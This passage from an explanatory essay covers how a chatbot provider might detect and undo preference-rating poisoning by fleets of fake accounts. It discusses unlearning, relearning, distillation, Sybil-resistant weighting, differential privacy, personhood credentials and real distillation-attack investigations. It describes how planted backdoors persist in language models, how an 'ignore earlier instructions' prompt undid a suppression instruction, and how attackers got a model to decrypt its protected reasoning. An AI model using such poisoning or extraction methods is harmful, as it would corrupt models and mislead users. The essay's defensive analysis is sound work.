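The provider needs to calculate importance over the full training data only once and can then delete the data, which suits a company that has promised to keep chats for a limited time. But Foster and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) adapted it to language models, where a threshold of 0.5 worked best for suppressing hazardous biology. At that setting the rule also shrinks weights that matter less to the unwanted material than to everything else, so specialised and general weights may not separate neatly in a chatbot.

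### The airline, two ways

| | Negative preference optimization | Selective synaptic dampening |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | The 300 records, a frozen copy of the model and a set of good records | The 300 records and each weight's importance over all the ratings |
| Changes | Potentially every weight, slightly, over many steps | Selected weights, in one step |
| May damage | Other answers about this airline or about safety licences | Anything else that relies on the selected weights |

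The 100 missed records affect the two methods differently. With NPO, they can end up among the good records. If the provider draws 10,000 good records at random from the 999,700 ratings that remain of its million, it should expect only one from the fleet. But if it picks all 500 remaining ratings that mention the airline, to protect true facts about it, one in five would train the model on the false claim again. The provider would do better to check those 500 by hand or write new ones.

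Dampening is much less sensitive to the missed records. If a weight matters equally to all 400 of the fleet's records and to nothing else, its importance over the whole million records is 400/1,000,000, or 1/2,500, of its importance to the 300 known records. The rule with $\lambda = 1$ therefore shrinks the weight almost to zero. If the 100 missed records had never existed, the fraction would be about 1/3,333 and the outcome practically the same.

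Dampening is a strange repair for this kind of attack, however, because it shrinks weights to nearly zero. If the fleet moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.51, dampening would remove whatever pretraining had stored there along with the fleet's small change. In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) report that dampening lowered the accuracy of image classifiers with planted triggers by about 5.7% on average and by up to 20%. NPO looks like the safer choice for the airline, provided that somebody checks the good records.

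Standard benchmarks can miss the damage from either method. McKinney and colleagues compared edited models with the original on 30,000 everyday instructions and found that one edited with a method called ELM responded to simple C programs with non-sequiturs, although its score on a general-knowledge test had fallen by less than two points. *RA²* (2026) reports that a model edited to forget dangerous biology replied with a fragment about people involved in accidents in 2019 when a question about which blood cells carry oxygen followed biosecurity material. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) tested 23 removal methods on image classifiers and found even the leading ones inconsistent across scenarios. A provider therefore can't rely on a method's reputation. It has to read the edited model's answers to questions about this airline, other airlines and licences in general.

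### Teaching the right answer

The simplest remedy uses tools that every provider already has. Staff write questions about the airline, pair a correct answer with the false one, and run preference tuning again with the correct answer marked as better. This teaches the model what to say in place of the false answer. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that methods that trained a model to answer "I don't know" about authors it was meant to forget tended to make it answer common-sense questions the same way.

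This can work with little data. Souly and colleagues needed no more than 100 targeted examples to weaken their backdoor. Data on other subjects does less. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned a small reasoning model and then trained it with DPO on 10,000 samples of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning. The attack still succeeded more than half the time, and the model's benchmark scores fell. For the airline, 100 well-made pairs on the licence would probably achieve more than 10,000 good ratings on other subjects.

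The correction may wear off with further training, though. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to refuse harmful requests only after pretraining, and trained it further on school mathematics. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by 11.58 percentage points. The model also learned the fleet's behavior after pretraining, so that might fade too, and it is hard to say whether the behavior or the correction would fade first.

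### Suppressed or removed

A model that no longer repeats the claim may still hold it in its weights. Suppression makes the model unlikely to repeat the claim, while removal erases the claim from the weights, so the model would have to learn it again from scratch.

Lee and colleagues showed that a model can appear to have lost knowledge that it has only suppressed. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they then trained both on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. Matching a retrained model's answers, even perfectly, therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge has been removed.

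The edits tend to be shallow. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), an edited model's internal signals for a given input hardly changed in the first two-thirds of its layers and diverged only near the output. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why the removed knowledge comes back. The edit makes all the answers containing that knowledge less likely but may leave their relative probabilities intact, so later training on a related subject can make them all more likely again.

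Researchers test for this by training the edited model further. A fair test gives a retrained model the same extra training, as *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) does with models of knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts), because any model can learn a fact that the new data teach. The results for language models are mostly discouraging:

- McKinney and colleagues edited models to suppress hazardous biology. After 200 steps of further training, nearly all of it was back. For two older methods, even Wikipedia text was enough. K-FADE held out better against Wikipedia but not against ordinary biology papers.
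- Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a model forget the names of TOFU authors and then trained it on harmless questions. Questions about other authors, worded like the forgotten ones, brought the names back far more readily than differently worded questions about the same authors.
- In Marosi and Antal (2026), *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, chess models unlearned how to answer a check by gradient ascent. Within 12 steps of renewed training that never taught this skill, they put 81% to 91% of the relevant probability on legal replies. Models that had never learned the skill barely moved.
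- *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) found a more durable edit. A secret came back after one to three steps of training on the secret itself, but stayed hidden through 50 steps on other text.

The editing method also affects how much forgotten material returns. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), models edited with NPO recovered the least when retrained on a tenth of that material. Paraphrasing the bad questions before the edit may also help. Yoon and colleagues found that using many paraphrases made the forgotten names much harder to recover. An operator who had a language model word every prompt differently may already have given the provider some of these paraphrases.

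None of these experiments removed a claim that ratings had planted, and most dealt with knowledge that a model had seen far more than 400 times. A suppressed claim also does no harm while it stays suppressed, and ordinary users can't retrain a chatbot to bring it back. But the provider keeps training the model, and a company on a five-hour cycle like Cursor's may soon run another 200 steps. The operator might also return with a second fleet of accounts, which could probably revive the claim with fewer than 400 ratings if it was only hidden.

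McKinney and colleagues suggest a cheap defence, which is to save the edit and add it again after each round of training:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{new}} + (\theta_{\text{edited}} - \theta_{\text{before}})$$

Here $\theta_{\text{before}}$ and $\theta_{\text{edited}}$ are the weights before and after the original edit, and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ are the weights after further training. Reapplying the saved edit reduced the hazardous knowledge again, even in models that had just trained on the forbidden material itself, and it worked better with K-FADE than with the two older methods. Nobody knows for how many rounds of training the saved edit would keep working.

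### Copying the edited model into a fresh one

Distillation offers a more lasting repair. It trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. If the teacher's outputs never contain the claim, the student has little chance to learn it, even if the teacher's weights still encode it. Lee and colleagues distilled edited models into students with random starting weights. The students relearned the forgotten material much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases about as slowly as models that had never seen it.

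Starting from random weights means training a whole model, so they also tried damaging the edited model and repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-m)\,\theta_{\text{edited}} + m\,s\,N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $s$ its scale and $m$ the share of the old weights that the noise replaces. More noise made relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the compute. On a more realistic test with Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the repaired model scored 4.88% lower on general knowledge, perhaps because the researchers could afford to distil on only a tiny amount of text.

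The same approach can make the effect of an emergency instruction permanent. In *DUET* (2026), putting a written instruction before each prompt cut a model's score on Harry Potter questions from 40 to 4.5, but telling the model to ignore earlier instructions brought the score back to 37.6. A student distilled from the instructed model scored 6.0, and only 7.3 when it was also told to ignore earlier instructions. The provider of the airline chatbot could suppress the claim with an instruction on the first day and later distil the instructed model into a student.

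The text used for distillation needs cleaning too. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that a student memorised 706 training examples. When the researchers left those examples out and distilled again from the same teacher, the new student memorised four. The provider should therefore keep the fleet's 300 known records out of the text, along with any other answer that mentions the licence. A fresh student is also safer than a lightly damaged copy, because subliminal learning seems to occur only when the student has nearly the same weights as its teacher.

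This kind of distillation is expensive. For a model like Olmo 3, 60% to 80% of the full training cost would be $1.65 million to $2.2 million, roughly four to five times the estimated cost of repeating only the later stages of training. If the fleet's ratings entered at those later stages, repeating those stages without the known records is cheaper and removes the records exactly. Distillation makes more sense for a provider that already planned to distil the model, for instance to produce a smaller and cheaper version, because the only extra step is editing the teacher first.

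## The case for limiting every account in advance

The provider can delete, retrain or edit only after it finds the fleet's accounts, its records or the claim it was pushing, and a careful operator may leave too little to find. People who expect tracing to remain incomplete would rather limit what any account can teach the model, or how many accounts one person can open, before an attack begins.

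Under this approach the provider doesn't have to decide which accounts are fake. A limit applies to all of them, so it also weakens fleets that nobody ever notices. There is even a rough target to aim for. Hillel and colleagues found a measurable effect from 100 poisoned records, so a good limit would hold everything one operator submits well below the influence of 100 ordinary ratings. (How far below is unclear, because nobody has found the number at which ratings stop working.)

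### A cap on each account's records

The simplest limit is a cap on how many records training takes from each account. Without a cap, an operator could submit all 400 ratings of the herbal extract from a single account. A cap of one record per account would force the operator to use 400 accounts, but the fleet in this example already has that many.

A cap that strict would even raise the fleet's share of the data. If each of the 500,000 accounts has left at least one rating, the cap cuts 1,000,000 ratings to 500,000, and every rating it removes comes from an honest user. The fleet's 400 ratings then make up 0.08% of the total instead of 0.04%. That may not strengthen the attack much if the number of poisoned records matters more than their share, but the provider still loses half its data. A looser cap of, say, 20 would remove far fewer honest ratings and still serve a cap's main purpose,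 which is to force the operator to pay for more accounts instead of relying on a handful.

### Making some accounts count for less

If a rating from a new, unpaid or rarely used account counts a tenth as much as any other, the fleet's 400 ratings count as only 40. To get back to 400, the operator needs 4,000 accounts. US phone verifications for that many would cost about $1,040 at the average price on social and commercial platforms.

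The operator can also try to qualify its accounts for full weight. It can wait for them to age while a language model gives each one a few months of ordinary conversations, or buy accounts from real users, some of whom will sell. Payment is harder to fake, though *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that virtual cards get around credit card checks and subscription fees are hardest on people with low incomes. A provider that gave paying customers ten times the weight would also train mostly on their preferences.

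Economists have long known that identities that are easy to create force this kind of choice. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises two of the main results. Friedman and Resnick showed that when pseudonyms are easy to create, people have to distrust newcomers, which is inefficient because most newcomers are honest. Free pseudonyms avoid this problem if their owners can't replace them. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation rule can withstand false identities. A symmetric rule uses only the pattern of dealings among accounts and gives no account a special starting position, so an operator can copy the whole pattern with fakes. Some asymmetric rules, which start from particular trusted accounts, can withstand false identities.

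Phone numbers have a further weakness, because one number can often verify several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, compare the cost of $g$ accounts when each has its own number with the cost when $m$ accounts share one:

$$C_{\text{separate}} = g(K + c) \qquad\qquad C_{\text{shared}} = K\left\lceil \frac{g}{m} \right\rceil + gc$$

Here $K$ is the price of a phone number, $c$ is each account's other costs, and the brackets mean rounding up. If a phone number costs $1, other costs are $0.05 per account and five accounts can share a number, then 400 accounts cost $100 instead of $420. Using published phone-verification prices, the researchers found that per-account estimates overstated the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They also cite a study of Google accounts in which 58% of abusive accounts used phone numbers shared by five or more accounts.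 A provider can remove the saving by limiting how many accounts share a number, which adds no cost for a person who has only one account.

Old accounts are also reusable. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, distinguish resources that an attacker can buy once and reuse from those that take new effort each time. If 400 trusted accounts cost $1 each, an operator can use them in twelve training runs for $400. If each run instead required a new, non-transferable check costing $1 per account, the total would be $4,800. Weighting accounts by age or history therefore favors accounts that an operator can stockpile.

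### Starting from people the system already trusts

Solidago, a scoring system by Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024), is an example of the asymmetric kind. Since September 2023 it has powered Tournesol, a site where more than 10,000 people have compared YouTube videos to decide which should be recommended. Trust starts with users whose email addresses are hard to obtain in bulk, such as addresses at the World Health Organization rather than free ones from Proton Mail. Trusted users can vouch for others, who receive part of their trust. Under Tournesol's settings, one fully trusted person who vouches for fake accounts can add at most the trust of four fully trusted people, however many fake accounts there are.

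Everyone else still gets a vote, but Solidago limits the extra weight that it gives to all the insufficiently trusted users of a video combined:

$$\text{extra weight} \le 2 + 0.1 \times \text{total trust of those who rated the video}$$

Suppose 100 fully trusted people and 400 fake accounts rate the same video. The fake accounts' combined weight is limited to 12, so each gets a weight of 0.03, and together they count for 12 votes against 100 instead of 400 against 100. If no trusted person has rated the video, the fake accounts' combined weight is 2. The final step takes a modified median, which lets each unit of weight move a video's score by at most 0.1, on a scale where about 90% of users' scores lie within 1 of the middle. Without trusted raters, the fake accounts could therefore shift the score by at most 0.2, however many there were.

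This is especially useful for an obscure subject, where a fleet can easily outnumber honest raters. But it relies on everyone rating the same list of videos, and chatbot users almost never rate the same answer. If each of the fleet's 400 ratings were for a different answer, each answer would have only one untrusted vote, which is below the allowance of 2, so all 400 would count in full. A provider would first have to group answers by the claim they make, and the limit's effectiveness would depend on how accurate that grouping was.

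Fung and colleagues' FoolsGold needs no shared list because it compares the directions in which contributors pull the model. It subtracts each contributor's highest similarity score from 1 and, after some rescaling, uses the result as that contributor's weight. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, explain that FoolsGold tries to spare honest people who happen to be alike by lowering one contributor's similarity to another if the other has a closer match elsewhere. In their own variant, SybilWall, attackers succeeded more often with fewer fake participants, which gives attackers a reason to create fewer accounts, as a provider would want. They tested SybilWall on networks of devices training small models, not on ratings. They also found that FoolsGold's pairwise comparisons became very slow as participants multiplied, which would be a serious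 obstacle with 500,000 accounts.

### Agreement between people who usually differ

Bridging methods reward approval from users who normally disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where users write notes that add context to posts and rate one another's notes. A note needs support from raters whose past ratings differ, so a thousand like-minded accounts can't get it approved on their own. Solidago has a milder version, which under Tournesol's settings scores a video that nearly everyone finds good above one that half the users love and half hate.

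A provider might count praise for the herbal extract only if it came from both people who usually like alternative medicine and people who usually don't. The fleet's accounts have one rating each, so they belong to neither group and their praise would not be counted, but neither would praise from an honest person who has rated only one answer. An operator willing to do more work could also build two sets of accounts, have them disagree about politics and cookery for a few months, and then have both praise the extract. Adler and colleagues note that Community Notes requires each contributor to have a unique phone number, yet Hoang and colleagues cite press reports that coordinated groups had infiltrated it.

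Bridging also discards some of what a provider wants to learn. A true statement about vaccines may never win approval from both sides, and when a rare-disease patient rates a specialised answer, there may be nobody on the other side to agree with the rating.

### What differential privacy promises, and to how many

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee that training comes out nearly the same with or without any one person's data. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) applies it to all of a user's records together. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in one account's records, and let $M$ be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. For any set $S$ of possible models, such as all those that recommend the extract,

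$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means a stronger guarantee, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, which the calculation below sets to zero. One way to provide the guarantee is to average the gradients of each account's records, shrink any average that exceeds a fixed length, and add random noise to the total across accounts. The shrinking limits how much any one account can change the total, and the noise hides most of that change.

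The method was developed to protect privacy, but it also limits poisoning. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) proves that an attacker who can change only a given number of records can't push a differentially private model arbitrarily far towards their goal. For example, if clean training had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that recommends the extract, a single account with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ could raise that chance to at most about 1.1 in a million.

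For a fleet, the provider has to apply the inequality once for each account. Going from a dataset with none of the 400 accounts to one with all of them takes 400 steps, and each step can multiply the probability by $e^{0.1}$:

$$\left(e^{0.1}\right)^{400} = e^{40} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{17}$$

| Accounts in the fleet | Effective $\varepsilon$ | Largest factor | Limit on a one-in-a-million chance |
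|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 in a million |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million |
| 50 | 5 | 148 | 148 in a million |
| 400 | 40 | $2.4 \times 10^{17}$ | None |

Because a probability can't exceed 1, the inequality guarantees nothing for 400 accounts. To limit their combined effect to a factor of 2.7, the provider would need an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0025 per account, which requires 40 times as much noise in the simplest private methods.

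An attack could still fail even when the guarantee is empty. The inequality covers the worst case, and tighter versions exist for the usual private training method. Shrinking each account's contribution and adding noise may well weaken a real fleet, but the provider would have to test that by experiment.

The theory also doesn't fully cover preference tuning as companies might use it. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports results close to ordinary DPO on several benchmarks, but it protects one record at a time and leaves protection for whole users to later work. For an account with up to $k$ records, the guarantee weakens to $k\varepsilon$, so capping the number of records per account helps. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) protects all of one user's ratings but treats the prompts and answers as public. An operator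 also chooses the prompts, so a guarantee about ratings alone would leave out part of the attack.

### One person, one credential

Record caps, lower weights and differential privacy all limit each account separately, which is a weakness because the operator has 400 accounts. If each person could have only one account, the factor of $e^{40}$ would fall back to $e^{0.1}$.

Adler and colleagues proposed a way to get close to this without asking people who they are. Their personhood credential is a digital certificate that shows its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. Each issuer must give a person at most one credential, and nobody must be able to connect the holder's activity on different services, even if the issuer and the services share their records. Two of the three lead authors worked at OpenAI and the third at Microsoft, so the proposal came partly from companies that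 would use it.

An issuer might be a government that offers a credential to everyone with a tax number. It checks the person once, using something that software can't fake remotely, such as a passport or an in-person visit. When the holder signs up for a chatbot, their phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the provider that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. The provider sees a pseudonym that works only on its service, so it can tell if someone uses the same credential to open a second account. Credentials expire or need renewing so that stolen or sold ones are less useful.

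Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so that no single institution can shut someone out of the internet. A person could then hold a few credentials. With three issuers and one account per credential, an operator acting alone could have three accounts. The privacy guarantee would then be a factor of $e^{0.3}$, or 1.35. A fleet of 400 accounts would need credentials from at least 134 people.

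The largest system of this general kind is World ID, which Adler and colleagues neither endorse nor assess against their two requirements. Its Orb, a device roughly the size of a football, photographs a person's face and irises to check that they have not signed up before. The project reported 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, and *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (Axios, 2026) put the number at about 17.9 million people in April 2026. By then, its partners included Tinder and Docusign. In October, Zoom made World ID's check available to all its business customers, according to Torpey's *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Reddit's chief operating officer has suggested some proof of being human may become inevitable.

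Governments have moved more slowly. EU countries have until December 24, 2026 to offer a digital identity wallet, an optional phone app that can confirm facts about its user. In early December, a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

World's partners have not announced any use that involves deciding whose ratings train a model. A provider could start by requiring a credential only from people whose ratings are used in training. Anyone could still open a free account and talk to the model anonymously without a credential.

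### Who would lose out

About 850 million people have no official identity document, and Adler and colleagues expect refugees in particular to struggle with credentials based on such documents. If the provider required credentials only for ratings, these people could keep using the chatbot, but the model would stop learning from them. If speakers of a less common language were much less likely to have credentials, the model might become noticeably worse at answering them, and the provider would have less feedback to reveal the problem.

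Surveillance is a harder objection to answer, because a credential's privacy depends on how the issuer builds and runs it. World's supporters say its design is safe. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) describes a system that has no central database of individuals and encrypts each person's identity so that the company can't read it. Regulators have objected anyway, partly because the project gave people cryptocurrency for having their eyes scanned. In 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning and called the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive." In 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there, and the Philippine privacy regulator ruled that the payments invalidated users' consent. Sam Altman co-founded World and runs OpenAI, so he would have a stake in both the issuer and the service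 if ChatGPT ever required a World ID.

Even a private credential may change what people are willing to type. Adler and colleagues warn that users may fear a link between their words and their legal identity when none exists. People ask chatbots about abortions, debts and violent partners, and some would stop if they had to prove anything about themselves first. A hostile government could also withhold credentials from dissidents. These risks are the best reason not to require a credential for chatting, although users who need one to click thumbs-up may not bother.

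The most damaging objection to using credentials here is that people can rent them out. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if credentials are easy to lend, much as some workers now solve CAPTCHAs for bots for a fraction of a cent each. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* raises the same concern about World ID, whose limit holds only if people can't resell, share or automate the credential. No one seems to have measured the price of renting a credential, but organisers on Dianping paid established reviewers up to $5.98 per review. At that price, 400 ratings would cost $2,392, which is 23 times the cost of 400 US phone verifications but still affordable for a company selling a herbal extract. The operator would also have to recruit at least 134 strangers, any of whom could tell a journalist about the scheme.

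### Holding new ratings back

Even if limits don't stop a fleet of coordinated accounts, they can make its ratings easier to remove. A provider could keep ratings from new accounts out of training for 90 days, with their account codes attached. In that time, it might discover that 400 of the accounts had phone numbers from the same vendor, or had never returned after submitting one rating. It could then delete their ratings before any model learned from them.

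The delay should run from the date of the rating. If it ran from the day the account opened, an operator could open many accounts in January, wait until April and have every rating accepted immediately.

During the wait, the provider could also train two trial copies of the model, one on ordinary ratings alone and one on ordinary ratings mixed with the new ones. Clarke and colleagues' work on hidden habits suggests mixing the ratings because poisoned examples can look harmless when a model trains on them alone. Staff could then investigate any differences between the copies on the subjects that new accounts had rated most.

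When ratings from new accounts enter training, the provider can put them last, after saving a checkpoint of the model trained on established accounts. If a fleet later turns up among the new accounts, the provider returns to that checkpoint and repeats only the final part, without the fleet's ratings. If that part held a tenth of all ratings, exact removal would mean redoing about a tenth of the preference tuning, compared with 99.75% if the fleet's 400 records were scattered at random. The drawback is that no honest data would follow the fleet's ratings to weaken their effect.

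No published study appears to have tested a delay like this on chatbot ratings, and the delay would work badly for some providers. On Cursor's five-hour cycle, a rating held for 90 days would apply to a model 432 versions old. The delay would also hold back ratings from honest new users, whose complaints may be the ones a provider most needs to hear. The provider would also have to keep every new user's ratings linked to their account for three months, when it could otherwise remove the ID on the first day.

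## How reliably the members of a fleet can be identified

Deleting, retraining and editing all start from a list of accounts or records that the provider believes belong to the fleet. The quality of that list can be described by its recall, the share of the fleet that the provider has found, and its precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to the fleet. Low recall leaves poison in the training data, and low precision means honest people lose their ratings or accounts.

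No provider appears to have published either number for a fleet that sent ratings. The closest evidence comes from investigations of unauthorised distillation, in which companies allegedly used thousands of accounts to collect a model's answers and train their own models on them. Providers have linked very large groups of accounts in these cases, but those accounts did far more than rate one answer each.

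### Linking accounts that copied a model

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through these accounts. As evidence, Anthropic cited matching IP addresses, request metadata (technical details that accompany each prompt), signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

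DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their traffic. Some prompts in these campaigns, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, looked harmless on their own. They looked suspicious when variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. When a new Claude model came out during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

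The labs reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to it in places where Anthropic does not offer it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers. A network identifier shared by such accounts may point to the reseller but reveal little about who wrote the prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba used, disguised with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections. After Anthropic banned the pool, Alibaba quickly switched to a second one. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

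Suppose the maker of the herbal extract rented 400 accounts from a network like that. The provider might correctly link all 20,000 accounts and still not know which 400 the maker had rented. It could drop every rating from the network, but it would also lose the ratings of the reseller's ordinary customers, and it could not say that one operator had directed all 20,000 accounts.

### From 860 requests a day to a single rating

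A company that copies a model needs a great many answers, so its accounts tend to be busy. The accounts in the February campaigns averaged nearly 700 exchanges each. The September report gives enough detail to calculate daily averages for several later campaigns, and *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) gives figures for one campaign against OpenAI.

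| Campaign | Accounts | Requests | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 273 | 770,609 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, two days | 4,000 | 16,000 | 2 |
| Herbal-extract fleet | 400 | 400 ratings | one rating in total |

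Moonshot's volume per account was low enough to pass for ordinary use. According to Anthropic, Moonshot was secretly forwarding its own customers' questions to Claude and showing them Claude's answers, so the prompts came from real people with real tasks. Anthropic still traced the network. It generally credits metadata and "signals of irregular activity", but doesn't say which of them exposed this network. Tracing a network therefore doesn't require high volume per account, although 300,000 requests in ten days gave investigators far more to compare than 400 ratings would.

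The campaign against OpenAI most closely resembles a rating fleet. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract the model's protected reasoning, the internal record of how it works through a task. The attackers copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another, where they asked the model to decrypt it and write it out. OpenAI was able to find 4,000 users who had each sent only four such prompts over two days, because hardly anyone else had a reason to make that request. A rating fleet's prompts can look odd too, but ordinary users are much more likely to type a quiz about herbal medicine than a request to decrypt reasoning.

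OpenAI also had time to watch the operation grow. It saw the first low-level activity at the start of July and shut the operation down on July 28, when the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. A fleet submitting ratings, by contrast, can finish in an afternoon and never come back. The provider can still look for the fleet afterwards if it kept the logs and has not yet trained on the ratings.

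As in these cases, shared connections and coordinated timing can help identify a rating fleet, because its operator also has to obtain and run many accounts. Payment details are mostly no help, since free accounts don't require them. Heavy use is also a poor signal. A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), published in September, addressed Chinese companies' copying of American models. It advised AI companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually high usage, and traffic on the scale of a whole enterprise. All three signals would miss a free account that asked one question and clicked thumbs-up. The advisory also recommended comparing activity across providers, which might be more useful if the same accounts were rating several chatbots.

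The most impressive published result is a fall of around 90 to 99% in harvested data, which Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October on early evidence. The company attributed the improvement to safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). So the accounts got less out of each request, which is closer to limiting every account's influence in advance than to linking accounts. For that reason, and because Anthropic can only count the harvesting it knows about, the figure can't be read as 90 to 99% recall.

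### The accusers hold the evidence

Almost all public information about these campaigns comes from the companies that made the accusations. They hold the logs, compete with the firms they accuse, and have a stake in any resulting policy. In its February post, Anthropic argued that the attacks strengthened the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported. These interests don't make the findings wrong, but outsiders can't check which accounts the investigators counted or how many they included by mistake.

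The published figures are hard to compare because they cover different periods and may count accounts differently. In June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million interactions over six weeks, as CyberScoop reported. In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total between May and July at more than 151 million exchanges, and described a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and a peak of more than 3,500.

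OpenAI was more cautious about who was responsible. It tied only a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether all of it was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI, citing security, published no technical evidence for the link. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, so more than one group had found this kind of weakness, and some of the 15,000 users could have had no connection to one another.

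The advisory from the three agencies names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name outside China). The agencies said the Chinese government was likely aware of the copying. They have their own intelligence sources, which gives the advisory weight, but it is not a fully independent check because, according to Caixin Global (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic pressed hard for the investigation. Anthropic's September report also covers Xiaomi and SenseTime, which are not among the six, and leaves out StepFun.

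eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on September 9, saying they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique. Moonshot did not answer a request for comment before CyberScoop published its July article. The ministry's view of distillation has support in Silicon Valley. Caixin Global describes a July letter from Nvidia's chief executive, co-signed by Meta and Microsoft among others, that urged policymakers not to confuse normal model development with unauthorised data collection. But the legitimacy of distillation has no bearing on whether 24,000 accounts belonged together. The ministry disputes that link only by saying the allegations lack factual grounds, and the public can't settle the dispute without the logs.

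### Linked accounts with an unknown operator

Providers can often tell that accounts belong together long before they can name the person behind them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that it judged were "likely originating from China". One cluster produced comments and images claiming that data centers were raising families' electricity bills. The other criticised US tariffs and requested images that showed President Trump but left out Xi Jinping.

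OpenAI had unusually revealing evidence about the tariff cluster. One user called their social media accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with criticism, and asked for content that would benefit China. OpenAI concluded that the accounts were likely supporting the interests of the Chinese Communist Party, but it "could not establish the operators’ precise institutional affiliation". They might have worked for a ministry, a contractor or a local office.

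Investigators are often unsure where a coordinated operation comes from. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes comment spam "apparently from the Philippines" and influence attempts "potentially linked with Russia and Iran," all of which the company had disrupted despite this uncertainty.

The operators of a rating fleet would probably reveal even less. They don't need the model to write propaganda for them, so they have no reason to explain their aims in a prompt. Who gains from a claim is only weak evidence of who runs the fleet. If 400 accounts praise a herbal extract, the manufacturer may have paid for them, but so may a shop that earns commission on sales, or a rival hoping that the manufacturer gets the blame. The provider can delete the ratings without knowing who paid for them.

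The data center cluster also shows the risk of judging accounts by their opinions. OpenAI said the operators were exploiting existing public concerns about energy prices, which means many real people held the same view. A search for accounts that complained about data centers would have mostly found those real people.

### 360 right and 500 wrong

Suppose a provider has a detector that finds 90% of a fleet and wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest accounts. Both figures are invented, and they would be good ones. Out of 500,000 accounts, 400 belong to the herbal-extract fleet and 499,600 don't. The detector finds 360 of the fleet's accounts and misses 40. It also flags about 500 honest ones. Its precision is

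$$\text{precision} = \frac{rF}{rF + fH} = \frac{360}{360 + 499.6} \approx 42\%$$

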